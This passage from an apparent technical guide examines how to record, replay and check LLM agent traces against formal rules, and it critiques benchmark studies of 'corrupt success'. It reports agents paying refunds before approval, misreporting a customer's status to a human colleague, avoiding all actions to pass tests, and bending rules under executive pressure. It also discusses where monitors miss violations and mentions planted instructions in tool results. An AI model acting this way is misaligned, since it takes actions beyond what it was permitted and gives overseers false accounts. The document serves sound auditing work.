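The guarantee also depends on whether every payment goes through the agent's recorder. If the shop's staff can issue refunds from a second screen with its own credentials, the recorder misses those payments. It also misses payments made directly with a leaked key. Rhodes and Kang, who work for a company developing this kind of system, found that their prototype added about 2.7 milliseconds to each run. It rejected every bypass they simulated, but they point out that the test's design guaranteed this result, because each bypass left a record without a valid authorisation. Their validator would have missed a payment that left no record.

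The code that runs the tool should write the record, using the actual arguments and reply. The agent's own account is a poor substitute. After the run on order 1187, the model might write "I checked the policy and issued the refund". A trace compiled from such summaries would put the approval before the payment and hide the violation of R1.

Even a record from the tool boundary contains only what came back to the shop. In the double refund described earlier, the provider paid but its reply was lost, so an accurate record would show a timeout. The shop can find such cases by using a unique reference for each payment to match its trace against the provider's ledger.

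| Shop's trace | Provider's ledger | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Refund succeeded | Payment | The records agree, if the order and amount also match |
| Timeout | Payment | The reply got lost; a retry could pay twice |
| No call | Payment | A payment from the staff screen, a leaked key or a recording failure |
| Refund succeeded | No payment | A delay, a reversal or a false record |

Reconciliation works only to the extent that the two sources are independent. The provider keeps its own ledger, so a fault in the shop's code is unlikely to affect it. Approvals are harder to check this way. If check_policy both decides on the refund and writes the only record of the decision, an error in that tool will affect both, and the shop would have to compare a sample of approvals with the written policy by hand.

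### What the agent's written reasoning is worth

Many models write out intermediate reasoning, known as a chain of thought, before they call a tool. Suppose the refund agent wrote, "The amount is small, so approval is a formality," before step 3. That sentence is also model output, and it doesn't establish why the agent paid early, because the actual reasons may appear nowhere in the text. Researchers call written reasoning faithful if it reflects what actually led to the action, which nobody can establish by reading the text alone.

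The model's reasoning does not affect whether the agent broke R1. The payment came before the approval. If the model had written "approval received", that would not have counted as an approval, because only check_policy can record one.

When developers diagnose a failure, the agent's written reasoning can suggest what to test. If the agent skipped the check because the amount was small, it should skip it less often at 95 dollars than at 42. The developers can run both versions many times and compare the rates. If the rates are the same, the stated reason probably did not cause the behaviour. A written plan to skip the check is a good reason to investigate, but a trace without such a plan does not show that the agent meant to follow the rule.

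Bindschaedler and colleagues leave reasoning out of their records. They argue that it varies between providers and model versions and raises questions of privacy and intellectual property, and that a provider's contract may forbid logging it. This is a sound choice for an audit log, since none of the shop's rules depend on reasoning. But it deprives the developers of a source of hypotheses. If the contract allows it, they might keep the reasoning in a separate store, labelled as model output, and delete it sooner than the audit log.

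### Replaying a run

Developers use "replay" for two procedures. In playback, they feed the stored model replies and tool results back through the surrounding code and the contract checkers, without calling the model. In re-execution, they run the model again on the stored inputs.

Playback is reliable if the trace is complete enough. After the shop tightened R1 to require an approval for the same order and amount, it could check last month's runs against the new version if the old records included the amount approved. This is a good reason to store full tool arguments and results even when no current rule needs them.

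Re-execution is more demanding. Rhodes and Kang say the shop would have to keep the versions of the agent and the model, the policy, the stored memory, the tool definitions, the random seeds and every outside input. They prove that a replay then gives the same result and the same changes to data, provided that the list includes every input on which a step depends and the software always produces the same output from the same input.

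The last assumption is hard to meet with a hosted model. A seed is a number that fixes the random choices in a model's output. The shop can use one only if the provider accepts it, and the seed helps only while the provider keeps the model and the software that runs it unchanged. Once the provider withdraws that version, the shop can't re-execute the run. Paduraru and colleagues store the seed, the tool results, the retrieved documents and any injected faults, and expect this to allow exact reproduction in automated tests. With a hosted model, the developers would also need to store the model's replies, and the test would then play those back instead of running the model again.

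A re-executed run can also make different tool calls from the recorded one. On a second attempt at order 1187, the agent might call check_policy at step 3, where the stored result belongs to issue_refund. The developers therefore need simulated tools that can handle calls in any order and never move real money. Even if the agent behaves correctly the second time, the original violation still counts. The agent may pay early in only one run out of ten, and a single re-execution would usually miss it.

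### Privacy and retention

The events themselves take little storage space. Rhodes and Kang found that a run of eight events compresses to about 1.1 kilobytes, so 10,000 runs a day take up about 330 megabytes over 30 days. Storing inputs, such as documents and full tool replies, can multiply that by ten to a hundred, to roughly 3 to 33 gigabytes.

Personal data is the harder problem, because a log detailed enough for an audit contains names, purchases and complaints. Redaction reduces the exposure but can make rules undecidable, as removing the amounts would do to R2. Replacing an order number with its hash gives little protection, since anyone can hash every possible order number and look for a match. Nian and colleagues see an unresolved conflict between keeping detailed records and the legal principle of collecting as little data as possible.

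One partial solution is to encrypt the contents and keep only their hashes in the chain. In the system of Bindschaedler and colleagues, every event has its own key, so an auditor who needs three events out of a thousand receives only three keys. The shop can later make contents unreadable by destroying keys, without breaking the chain. But deleting one customer's data is awkward, because the system derives the event keys from a key shared across the batch. The shop would have to destroy the batch key too and find another way to preserve access to the remaining events. The paper's formula also derives the batch keys from a master secret, so erasure is not final while that secret survives. Bindschaedler and colleagues do not claim that the method satisfies European data protection law.

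How long the shop should keep the contents depends on what it needs them for. Legal logging duties may set a minimum, and the finance manager will want the contents for as long as a customer can dispute a refund. Once they are deleted, nobody can check an old run against a revised rule. The shop should therefore keep each verdict, and the version of the rule that produced it, for longer than the contents.

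## Writing rules that a machine can check

R1 to R5 are still English sentences, so two engineers could write checkers that give different results for the same trace. The engineers might disagree about whether a session with no refund satisfies R1, or whether an approval for one order permits a refund on another. Once the shop has written a rule in a formal language, anyone can work out how it applies to such cases before the agent runs.

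### From functions to agents

Design by contract, which *Agent Behavioral Contracts* credits to Bertrand Meyer (1992), attaches three kinds of condition to a piece of code. A precondition must hold before the code runs, a postcondition must hold when it finishes, and an invariant must hold before and after every call. For issue_refund, the precondition could be that a matching approval is on record, the postcondition that the customer has the money, and the invariant that total refunds never exceed what the customer paid. The caller is at fault if the precondition is false, and the function is at fault if the precondition is true but the postcondition fails.

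A conventional function usually gives the same output for the same input and stored data, so an engineer who finds a broken contract can reproduce the failure. An agent may act differently on a second attempt. Paduraru and colleagues model each action as a random draw from a distribution that depends on the agent's instructions, its context and the shared memory. Each trace still either passes or fails a contract, but a claim about the agent must include a failure rate, the ε introduced earlier.

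An agent also makes a series of calls, so its contracts must refer to the order of events. A precondition on a single function can refer to this order only if a stored field records what happened earlier.

### Temporal logic on finite traces

Linear temporal logic is a formal language for statements about the order of events. Its variant for finite traces, LTLf, suits agents because their sessions end. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) uses LTLf to write contracts on tool calls for a system called ContrAgent.

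A formula starts from propositions that are true or false at each step. R1 and R3 need three:

- r: the agent calls issue_refund.
- a: check_policy returns an approval.
- c: the customer receives a confirmation.

LTLf adds four operators to the usual "not" (¬), "or" (∨) and "if, then" (→).

| Operator | Name | True at a step if |
|---|---|---|
| G p | Always | p holds at this step and at every later one |
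| F p | Eventually | p holds at this step or at some later one |
| X p | Next | There is a next step and p holds there |
| p U q | Until | q holds now or later, and p holds at every step before that |

The shop's first three rules then become:

R1: (¬r U a) ∨ G ¬r

R2: G (r → amount ≤ 100)

R3: G (r → F c)

R1 holds if no refund comes before the first approval, or if there is never a refund. Without the second condition, a run in which the customer only asked about a delivery date would violate R1, because "until" requires an approval to occur at some point. R3 requires a confirmation at some point after each refund. If R3 used X instead of F, the confirmation would have to be the next step, and the run on order 1187 would break the rule because the agent called check_policy between the refund and the confirmation.

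The meaning of "next" also depends on what counts as a step. Xiao and colleagues count only the agent's own actions and attach each tool's result to the call that produced it, so they would not count the customer's request as a step. R1, R2 and R3 give the same verdicts on order 1187 under either convention, but a rule that uses X may give different ones.

### Two automata on order 1187

Standard algorithms turn any LTLf formula into an automaton, a set of states and moves between them that reads a trace one step at a time. The automaton for R1 starts in the state "no approval yet". An approval moves it to "cleared" and a refund moves it to "broken". It then stays in that state whatever happens later. The automaton for R3 starts in "nothing owed". A refund moves it to "confirmation owed", and a confirmation moves it back.

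| Step | Event | R1 | R3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The customer asks for a refund | No approval yet | Nothing owed |
| 2 | lookup_order returns 42 dollars | No approval yet | Nothing owed |
| 3 | issue_refund pays 42 dollars | Broken | Confirmation owed |
| 4 | check_policy approves | Broken | Confirmation owed |
| 5 | The customer receives a confirmation | Broken | Nothing owed |

R1 fails permanently at step 3, because no later approval can come before a payment that has already gone out. R3 is still pending then. It would have failed if the session had ended at step 3 or 4, but the confirmation at step 5 satisfies it.

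Researchers in runtime verification capture this difference with four verdicts for an unfinished trace: provisionally true, permanently true, provisionally false and permanently false. R1 is a safety property, meaning that every violation becomes permanent at an identifiable step. Xiao and colleagues prove that, for safety properties, a checker running alongside the agent gives the same verdict as one reading the finished trace, provided the contract's assumption holds. R3 is not a safety property, so its checker must check again when the session ends. If the shop required a confirmation within three steps of the refund, the checker would detect a missing confirmation while the session was still running.

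An automaton has a fixed number of states, so it cannot add up arbitrary sums of money. ContrAgent keeps counters outside the automaton and passes it only the result of a comparison, such as whether the amount is at most 100. The published vocabulary covers the number of calls to a tool, the value of an argument and several other quantities, but not the running total of an argument. For R5, the shop would have to add a running total to the vocabulary. It would also have to load earlier refunds from its database, because the counters cover only one session.

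### Assumptions, guarantees and blame

A ContrAgent contract consists of an assumption about the environment and a guarantee about the agent, each written as a formula. A trace satisfies the contract if the guarantee holds or the assumption fails. The assumption may mention only things the environment determines, such as tool results, user input and permissions. The guarantee may also mention the agent's calls and their arguments. In one possible contract for the refund agent, the assumption is that check_policy never returns an error, and the guarantee is R1.

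At each step, the contract has one of three verdicts:

- IDLE: the assumption has failed permanently, so the contract no longer binds the agent.
- FAIL: the guarantee has failed permanently and the assumption has not.
- ACTIVE: neither has failed permanently.

ACTIVE is a provisional verdict, not a pass. For example, a contract for R3 is ACTIVE after step 3 even though the agent still has to provide a confirmation. Provisional verdicts become final when the session ends, and if the confirmation is still missing, the verdict becomes FAIL.

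To divide blame between the environment and the agent over a set of contracts, ContrAgent ranks FAIL lowest and IDLE highest, then reports the highest and lowest verdicts in the set. If the highest is IDLE, the environment broke at least one assumption. If the lowest is FAIL, the agent broke at least one guarantee. Both can happen in one session, for example when check_policy returns an error and the agent then pays 150 dollars. The contract for R1 is then IDLE, a separate contract for R2 with no assumption is FAIL, and ContrAgent reports both verdicts.

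This scheme can excuse violations that are the agent's fault. Suppose that on order 1187 check_policy had returned an error at step 4 instead of an approval. The contract would reach FAIL at step 3, when the agent paid, and change to IDLE at step 4, when the assumption failed. The final report would attribute the failure only to the environment, although the agent had paid before calling check_policy. Xiao and colleagues warn that if an assumption depends on later events, blame is provisional until the trace is complete. The problem affects the scoring of recorded runs but not gating, because a gate using the same contract would have stopped the payment at step 3.

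The shop can avoid it by giving R1 no assumption, so that R1 binds the agent whatever the policy service does. Error-handling instructions, such as "if the check fails, pay nothing and explain why", then belong in the guarantee.

### Finding rules that conflict

Rules from different departments can contradict each other. Before using a set of contracts, ContrAgent tests whether any single trace could satisfy all their assumptions and guarantees. If none could, it searches for the smallest groups of contracts that clash. It excludes groups that clash only because their assumptions can never hold at the same time, and reports the rest for a person to resolve.

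Suppose customer service wants the agent to refund every damaged item during the session, while the finance manager wants no refund after a report of damage, because a person must inspect the item first. With d for "the customer reports damage", the rules are:

G (d → F r)

G (d → G ¬r)

No agent can obey both rules once a customer reports damage. But a trace in which nobody reports damage satisfies both formulas, so the test succeeds and the conflict goes unnoticed. If each contract includes the assumption F d, meaning that a customer does report damage, the test fails and ContrAgent reports the conflict. Contract authors therefore need to run the test on the rules as written and also with each trigger assumed to occur.

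### Allowing for chance and recovery

ContrAgent judges one trace at a time. *Agent Behavioral Contracts*, by Varun Bhardwaj, puts probability into the definition of the contract. It separates hard rules, which the agent must never break, from soft rules, which it may break briefly, and adds recovery actions for the soft ones. An agent satisfies a contract with parameters p, δ and k if, from a valid starting state:

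- with probability at least p, every hard rule holds at every step of the session;
- with probability at least p, whenever the share of soft rules that hold drops below 1 − δ, it returns to at least 1 − δ within k steps.

Suppose the shop treats R1 and R2 as hard, adds ten soft rules about style, and sets p = 0.99, δ = 0.1 and k = 3. Up to one session in a hundred may then break a hard rule. The agent may break one style rule at any time, and if it breaks two, it has three steps to correct at least one of them.

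The soft condition allows frequent lapses. An agent could break all ten style rules at every second step and still meet it, because each lapse would end one step later. An agent that broke the same style rule in every message would also meet it. Because these rules apply to one state or action at a time, R1 can be checked only if the state includes a field that records whether an approval has arrived.

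*Agent Behavioral Contracts* gives a calculation to show the value of recovery. If an agent complies at each step with probability 0.99, independently of the other steps, it gets through 100 steps without a violation with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. If recovery repairs 95% of violations, the probability that none remains unrepaired is at least

1 − 100 × 0.01 × 0.05 = 0.95.

The two percentages describe different events, however. Recovery shortens violations but does not make them less frequent. That is useful when the agent has been rude, but a corrected message does not bring back money the agent paid without approval.

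The paper also calculates how reliability falls along a chain of agents. If five agents each have a 95% chance of keeping their contracts, and each of the four handoffs between them has a 98% chance of working, the whole chain has about a 71% chance of succeeding, assuming failures are independent. Without that assumption, the chance is still at least 67%, which is 100% minus the sum of the failure rates.

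### Does drift settle down?

Bhardwaj's main theorem concerns drift, the gradual departure of an agent from its intended behaviour during a long session. The drift score D runs from 0 to 1. It combines the share of rules broken with a measure of how far the agent's mix of actions differs from the mix in approved runs. The theorem assumes that D follows the equation

dD = (α − γD) dt + σ dW

The α term increases drift at a constant rate, the γ term reduces it in proportion to its current size, and σ dW is random noise. This is a mean-reverting process. Its long-run average is D = α/γ, where the increase and the reduction balance.

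With invented values of α = 0.02 and γ = 0.2 per turn, the long-run average drift is 0.02/0.2 = 0.1. An agent that starts at zero reaches an average drift of 0.063 after five turns and 0.086 after ten. Doubling γ halves the long-run average to 0.05. With γ = 0.2 and σ = 0.02, the long-run chance of drift above 0.2 is at most about 0.7% by the theorem.

These results follow if drift behaves as the equation assumes, but the paper's experiments give little support for that. A mean-reverting process that starts low should rise quickly and then level off. In 12-turn sessions, the drift of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 stayed near 0.083 for eight turns and then climbed to 0.169. The other three models also showed a late rise. Bhardwaj fitted the equation to these curves with an R² of 0.49 to 0.75, where 1 is a perfect fit, and took this as confirmation. But the sessions ended while drift was still rising, so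 they cannot establish whether or where it would level off.

Under the theory, drift should also increase when developers switch off recovery, because recovery produces γ. In an experiment that removed parts of the contract one at a time, each of four models had the same mean drift to three decimal places with and without recovery, and even with every rule removed. Bhardwaj concludes that drift monitoring works independently of enforcement, but the result equally means that enforcement had no measurable effect on drift. This exact match is also surprising, because the paper describes the sessions as independent and the models' outputs are random.

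Sessions without a contract had no drift score, so the experiments cannot show that contracts reduce drift. The theorem's main condition, γ > α, adds little because it only keeps the long-run average below 1, and the score cannot exceed 1 by definition. A shop could still plot D turn by turn as a warning sign, but it should not use α/γ to predict what happens in longer sessions.

### What the benchmark and live sessions found

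Bhardwaj tested the checker on 200 constructed scenarios, and it found every planted violation. The traces already contained fields such as whether a reply included personal data, so the test did not measure how well anyone can extract those fields from real text. Bhardwaj acknowledges that the perfect score only means that the checker applies its own rules consistently.

The live experiments comprised 1,980 sessions. In the main experiment, seven models acted as financial advisers in 420 sessions of six turns each. Half the sessions had the contract rules in the prompt and a recovery step, and the other half had neither. Average compliance with hard rules was 97.3% with the contract and 96.1% without it, and the difference was statistically significant for only two of the seven models.

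On the reported figures, agents that had seen the soft rules kept them less often than agents that had not, with average compliance of 82.9% against 98.2%. The evaluator found 5.2 to 6.8 soft violations per session with the contract, depending on the model, and 0 to 0.3 without it. Bhardwaj calls this a transparency effect, arguing that the contract reveals violations that would otherwise go unseen. But the same evaluator also scored the sessions without contracts, so it should have found the hidden violations there too. The longer prompt, the recovery step or some difference in the scoring could be responsible, and the experiment cannot separate their effects.

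In the live sessions, a language model (GPT-4o-mini) checked whether each rule held, so the verdicts can vary for the same input, unlike an automaton's.

### What trace rules cannot express

A formula can use only values that some component has already recorded, so it cannot test meaning directly. ContrAgent can test whether a message matches a text pattern. If a rule treats any message to the customer containing the word "refund" as a confirmation, then "We could not process your refund" counts as one. *Agent Behavioral Contracts* allows conditions such as a tone score of at least 0.7, but a separate classifier must produce the score, and any error in it carries over into the verdict.

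The recorded state can also differ from the true one. In the double refund described earlier, the trace contains a timeout followed by one successful payment. A checker for R5 that adds up successful refunds counts 42 dollars, although the customer has received 84. *VIGIL* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which describes another system for enforcing rules on agents, notes that a computation inside an opaque script never appears as a tool call, so the system's checker cannot detect it. When Xiao and colleagues wrote contracts for a customer service benchmark, they kept the 37 policy rules that a checker could decide from tool names, arguments and call order, and left out rules that needed facts from the benchmark's database.

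Some requirements apply to several runs together. The shop may want two customers with identical claims to receive the same decision regardless of name. Each trace contains only one customer, so no formula about a single trace can detect unequal treatment. Computer scientists call such a requirement a hyperproperty, a condition on a set of traces. To check it, a tester has to run the same request under different names, repeat it enough times to distinguish a real difference from chance, and compare the results. A limit of one missed confirmation in a hundred also concerns many traces. R3 defines what counts as a miss, but the shop has to estimate the rate separately.

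### Translating policy text into formulas

Few people who write refund policies also write temporal logic, so developers may use a language model to translate policies into temporal logic. In ContrAgent, the model writes a formula with placeholders, and ordinary code replaces them with predicates from a fixed list. This prevents the model from inventing predicates, but the formula can still have the wrong meaning. ContrAgent therefore translates each formula back into English so that a person can compare it with the policy.

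The table shows five plausible translations of "no refund before approval" and their verdicts on four short traces. The proposition k is true whenever the agent calls check_policy, whatever the result. In the last formula, x is the order and m is the amount.

| Formula | Back in English | Order 1187 (should fail) | No approval, no refund (should pass) | Policy rejects, agent pays (should fail) | One approval, then refunds on two orders (should fail) |
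|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| G (r → F a) | An approval follows every refund | Passes: wrong | Passes | Fails | Fails |
| ¬r U a | An approval occurs, with no refund before it | Fails | Fails: wrong | Fails | Passes: wrong |
| (¬r U k) ∨ G ¬r | No refund before a policy check | Fails | Passes | Passes: wrong | Passes: wrong |
| (¬r U a) ∨ G ¬r | No refund before an approval | Fails | Passes | Fails | Passes: wrong |
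| G (r(x, m) → earlier a(x, m)) | Every refund has an earlier approval for the same order and amount | Fails | Passes | Fails | Fails |

Back-translation works well when the formula reverses the order of events, because "an approval follows every refund" is obviously not the policy. Reviewers can more easily miss other mistakes. They may not notice that "an approval occurs" requires an approval, and may read "a policy check" as a successful one. Xiao and colleagues use both forms for different purposes. One of their examples requires an approval in every session, and another formula requires only that the agent has called the policy check.

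"No refund before an approval" is the most difficult case because it matches the policy almost word for word, but the policy never specified which approval goes with which refund. The shop tightened R1 for this reason after its hazard analysis, and the tightened rule needs a language that can link values across calls. Li and colleagues built VIGIL's policy language to do this. In their example from automated driving, an agent used an unchecked estimate of the camera's motion to produce an image mask, then validated only the mask. A rule that required any validation would have accepted the run, but theirs required validation of the same item that the next step used.

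If the same model translates a policy into a formula and back, it may make the same error in both directions and describe a faulty formula in the policy's own words. Short example traces are a useful second check because a reviewer can decide, without reading any logic, whether an agent should pay after a rejection.

It is still unclear how often such mistakes occur. Xiao and colleagues had people inspect every set of contracts before their experiments and left the correctness of fully automatic translation to future work. VIGIL, which compiles written specifications into policies, detected 95.8% of the violations in 152 labelled runs, and 89.6% of its alarms were correct. Those figures cover the whole system, so a missed violation could come from a bad translation or from a misread trace. Until someone measures translation errors separately, the finance manager, who owns R1, should approve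 the rule's English wording together with a set of example traces and their expected verdicts.

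## Checking recorded runs against the rules

With approved rules and complete traces, the shop can review the refunds it has already paid. Suppose it has 1,000 sessions from last month, all of which passed their outcome checks. Some may be corrupt successes like order 1187. The shop wants to know how many are, and whether the agent, a rule or the record is at fault.

### From stored traces to a list of faults

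The rule checker runs first because it takes little compute and requires no interpretation. It reads each trace and marks every rule as kept, broken or undecidable. If a rule is undecidable, the developers should fix the recorder instead of accepting a guess from a less strict checker.

An automaton for R3 can check that a message went out after the refund, but not that the message gave the right amount. To check rules about meaning, the shop can use a model judge, a language model that receives a rule and a trace and returns a verdict with reasons. The question should be narrow, such as whether the message in step 5 confirms a refund of 42 dollars on order 1187. The judge should also name the step it relied on, so that a person can check the verdict quickly. Sharma and colleagues' tool, AgentPex, makes about nine model calls per trace, which cost an estimated 1.9 cents in total. At that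 price, judging all 1,000 sessions would cost the shop about 19 dollars.

People then check a sample of the verdicts, including some from sessions where the judge found nothing. Suppose the judge flags 50 of 1,000 sessions and the reviewers confirm 45. They also read 200 of the other 950 and find violations in 4. At that rate, the judge missed about 19 bad sessions, so it found 45 of roughly 64, or 70%. If the reviewers had read only the flagged sessions, they would have learned that 90% of the flags were right, but not how many bad sessions the judge missed.

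Next, the reviewers look for the first violation in each bad trace, because later ones often follow from it. An agent that invents a required argument may break the rule on arguments, depart from the expected plan and end in the wrong state, which gives three flags for one fault. But the first violation is not always the step that did the damage. Sharma and colleagues describe a related tool, AgentRx, that looks for the first failure from which a run could not recover. For example, if the refund agent looks up the wrong order, it can still correct itself until it pays a refund on that order.

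### Three counts of corrupt success

Most of the evidence on corrupt success comes from the benchmark τ-bench and its successor, τ²-bench. A language model plays a customer of an airline or shop (τ²-bench adds a telecom company), and the agent must follow a written policy. The score depends mainly on the final state of the database.

AgentPex used one language model, GPT-5 mini, both to extract the rules from the agent's instructions and to judge 140 τ²-bench traces from Claude 3.5 Sonnet against them. Of the 58 traces with a perfect score, 48 (83%) broke at least one rule. Some of the violations could matter to a customer. In 11 instances, the agent did arithmetic in its reply instead of using the calculator tool, as its instructions required.

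But a single formatting rule, which forbids the agent to write to the customer and call a tool in the same message, accounts for 449 of the 723 violations in the Claude traces. Sharma and colleagues do not report how many of the 58 perfect traces would still have a violation without this rule. Their other figures suggest that the 83% mainly measures how often Claude combined text with a tool call. On the most natural reading, 128 of the 140 traces broke the formatting rule, so only 12 did not. Ten of those 12 were the perfect traces with no violations, so at most two of the 48 perfect traces with violations could have followed the formatting rule. Any number of the 48 may also have broken other rules.

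The same formatting rule affected the results when Xiao and colleagues used ContrAgent to score 4,464 τ²-bench traces from four models. They counted a task as reliably done only if all four attempts reached the right final state (the outcome pass^4) and none broke any of 37 policy rules. Claude 3.7's score fell to zero in every domain. Between 97 and 99% of its successful traces broke the formatting rule, so they also calculated its score without that rule.

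| Domain | Claude 3.7, outcome only | Claude 3.7, all 37 rules | Claude 3.7, without the formatting rule | o4-mini, outcome only | o4-mini, all 37 rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retail | 59.6% | 0% | 59% | 45.6% | 41.2% |
| Airline | 36.0% | 0% | 26% | 38.0% | 30.0% |
| Telecom | 25.4% | 0% | 19% | 26.3% | 12.3% |

Without the formatting rule, Claude loses almost nothing in retail and 10 and 6 points in the other two domains. OpenAI's o4-mini lost more than half its score in telecom, where it often acted before looking up the customer's data usage. This error, which is closer to the fault on order 1187, appeared in 46% of the model's successful telecom traces.

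The formatting rule also has a purpose. If the refund agent writes "your refund has gone out" in the same message that calls issue_refund, the customer reads it before anyone knows whether the payment worked. A shop could forbid the agent to announce a result before the tool has returned one, but still allow harmless remarks such as "one moment, please".

In *Beyond Task Completion*, Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026) examined what agents said as well as what they did. GPT-5, Kimi-K2-Thinking and Mistral-Large-3 attempted each airline and retail task in τ-bench four times, and GPT-5 judged the transcripts. A success counted as corrupt if the agent broke the policy, misstated it, reported false data, claimed an action it had not taken, failed to take one it had promised, ignored the customer's wishes or left a question unanswered. Between 27% and 78% of successes were corrupt, depending on the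 model and the domain. Excluding corrupt successes could also change which model to choose. In retail, Mistral had a higher success rate than Kimi, 68% against 61%, but only 16% of its runs were both successful and free of corruption, against 27% of Kimi's.

In one GPT-5 case, a customer falsely claimed to be a Gold member and demanded compensation for a delayed flight. The agent looked up her record, which listed her as a regular member, but then passed her to a human colleague with a summary that described her as a Gold member. The run earned full marks because the agent had looked up her record and the database had not changed, although the colleague might well have paid her compensation she was not entitled to.

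The researchers read all 131 successes that the judge flagged as corrupt in the airline domain and confirmed 124 of them, including 30 of the 32 from GPT-5. They reviewed only flagged cases, so the number of corrupt successes the judge missed is unknown. GPT-5 may also have judged its own runs too leniently, since a model that misreads a policy as an agent may misread it the same way as a judge.

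Much of the total comes from the broad definition of a fault. Only 13 of the 32 GPT-5 cases involved an action or decision that the policy did not allow. Those 13 are roughly 11% of GPT-5's successful airline runs, compared with 27% for all kinds of fault. The 11% figure is the better comparison for the shop's R1, R2 and R5, which restrict what the agent may pay.

### Why another study found almost none

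Yu (2026), in *Policy-Verified Self-Training*, wanted to train an agent on its own successful runs after a policy checker had removed those that broke a rule. On the τ²-bench airline tasks, 10 of 189 successful runs (5%) broke a rule without a gate, and 1 of 152 (1%) did with a gate in place. The checker therefore had little to remove, even though the other studies had found widespread violations in this domain.

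| Source | Runs | What the checker covered | Successful runs with a violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharma and colleagues | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, three domains | Rules that a model extracted from the instructions, including style | 48 of 58 (83%) |
| Cao and colleagues | Mistral-Large-3, airline | Actions, statements and unanswered questions | 78% |
| Cao and colleagues | GPT-5, airline | The same | 27% |
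| Yu, citing earlier work | Gemma-4-26B, airline, no gate | Policy clauses encoded as rules | 17 of 98 (17%) |
| Yu | Training runs, airline, no gate | 16 hand-written rules, applied to tool calls | 10 of 189 (5%) |
| Yu | Training runs, airline, with a gate | The same | 1 of 152 (under 1%) |

Part of the gap comes from the choice of rules. A checker that looks only at tool calls would not flag the false Gold membership or the polite remarks that AgentPex counts as a breach of style. The last row is also low because the gate had already blocked many of the calls that would have counted as violations.

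Yu's explanation is that a forbidden change in these airline tasks usually leaves the database in a state that differs from the expected one. The run then fails the outcome check, so its violation never appears among the successes. The untrained model completed only 21.7% of a set of held-out tasks, and 88.5% of its calls that changed data broke a rule. By contrast, the shop's outcome check does not filter out runs in which the refund agent pays early on an order that qualifies for a refund.

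Agents can also avoid violations by doing nothing. One model in the training study stopped making calls that change data. It made none in 60 conversations and still passed 31.7% of them. Some airline tasks require only a refusal, and a clean success on one of these is no evidence that the agent would follow the rules when it had a payment to make. The shop should therefore report R1 violations per session in which the agent paid a refund, excluding sessions where a customer only asked about delivery.

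The agent and the customers also make a difference. The Gemma runs in the table used the same airline domain without a gate, and 17% of their successes broke an encoded rule. In *Beyond Goodhart's Law* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), six models had compliance rates of 94 to 99% on neutral requests, but 30 to 79% when the request appeared to come from a senior executive. These rates are weighted averages over rules, so a run that breaks one of 20 equally weighted rules scores 95%, whereas Cao and colleagues would count it as wholly corrupt.

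The shop cannot use any of these percentages as its refund agent's rate, because they are based on different rules, customers and definitions of success.

### Rule checkers and model judges compared

A checker's precision is the share of its alarms that are correct, and its recall is the share of real violations that it finds. Xiao and colleagues tested ContrAgent on R-Judge, a set of 571 recorded agent conversations that people had labelled safe or unsafe, and measured 97.0% precision and 87.0% recall. ContrAgent therefore missed about 39 of the 301 unsafe conversations and raised false alarms on about 8 of the 270 safe ones.

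On a score that combines the two measures, ContrAgent reached 91.8%, compared with 74.4% for GPT-4o as a judge and about 89% for people. AgentAuditor, a model judge that consults a memory of earlier cases, scored higher than ContrAgent. The researchers derived ContrAgent's contracts from R-Judge's own list of risks, so the rules suited the test unusually well. In most of the harmful runs that ContrAgent missed, the harm lay in the meaning of the run and left no telltale pattern of tool calls. A model judge has the advantage in such cases.

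Precision would be lower in a shop where violations are rare than on R-Judge, where more than half the records are unsafe. If only 1% of 10,000 refund sessions broke a rule, and the checker had the same recall and false alarm rate (8 in 270), it would find 87 of the 100 bad sessions. It would also raise about 290 false alarms, so fewer than a quarter of its alarms would be real.

False alarms may be less common when the rules concern plain facts about tool calls. Xiao and colleagues also replayed traces from 23 models on SOPBench, a benchmark of customer service procedures. For 19 of the models, the checker wrongly flagged fewer than 1% of the safe traces. But it caught only about 75% of the 5,435 unsafe traces. Giving it perfect information about whether the agent's main action had succeeded, the fact that mattered most to its verdicts, raised that share by only 0.3 percentage points. The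 checker missed the other violations because no contract covered them, not because it misread the traces.

There is less evidence on model judges, and it covers whether the violations they report are real more than whether they miss any. Cao and colleagues checked a random sample of 150 of their judge's findings by hand and agreed with 134, or 89.3%. For 238 findings that an agent had taken an unnecessary or forbidden action, they used a mechanical test, checking whether the trace contained an action missing from the benchmark's list of expected actions. It did in 215 cases, or about 90%. Sharma and colleagues had people check 13 violations that AgentPex reported in the telecom domain, and all 13 were correct. They also compared ten extracted rules with the agent's instructions. Nine matched fully, and the tenth had lost a condition. Such an omission can cause false reports, because a judge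 given the rule "no refunds" instead of "no refunds after 30 days" will report refunds that the policy allows.

A model judge, unlike a rule checker, may give a different verdict when run again on the same trace. AgentPex judged each trace once, with a setting that makes the model's output partly random, and Sharma and colleagues did not measure how much the scores would change on a second run. The shop can measure this by running its judge five times on a hundred traces and counting the traces on which the verdicts differ. Those traces are good candidates for human review, but the judge can also be wrong on traces where all five verdicts agree.

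The rule checker is also faster. ContrAgent typically took about 0.6 milliseconds to check a τ²-bench tool call against 43 contracts, while AgentPex took an average of 139 seconds per trace. That delay would matter a great deal if the check had to finish before each payment, but it hardly matters for a monthly review.

### When the test is wrong

People who read whole transcripts find errors in the tests as well as in the agents. In one τ-bench run, a simulated customer asked to cancel a ticket, which the policy did not allow. GPT-5 refused this and two further requests that were also against the rules, then offered her a new booking on another date. The simulated customer accepted but ended the conversation in the same message, so GPT-5 could not make the booking.

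The judge recorded that the agent had failed to carry out a promised action, although the simulator had caused the failure. The run received full marks on the outcome check, but Cao and colleagues point out that it would have received none if the booking had gone through. The benchmark required the database to stay unchanged, and its designers had not considered that an agent might refuse properly and then make a legitimate new booking. The agent's one real fault in this run was trying to transfer the customer after she had told it not to. Some of the errors recorded against Mistral also came from conversations that the simulator had cut short. A count of corrupt successes therefore needs a category for faults in the test environment, or developers will spend time correcting agents that did nothing wrong.

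Rules can be wrong in a similar way. Yu also checked runs from AgentDojo, a benchmark in which tool results contain planted instructions. Of 570 successful training runs, 71 contained a call the rules forbade. In 26 of the 71, the forbidden call was the action the user had requested. For example, a banking rule blocked payments to anyone not named by the user or in the account history, but one task required such a payment. Without those 26 runs, the violation rate falls from 12% to 8%.

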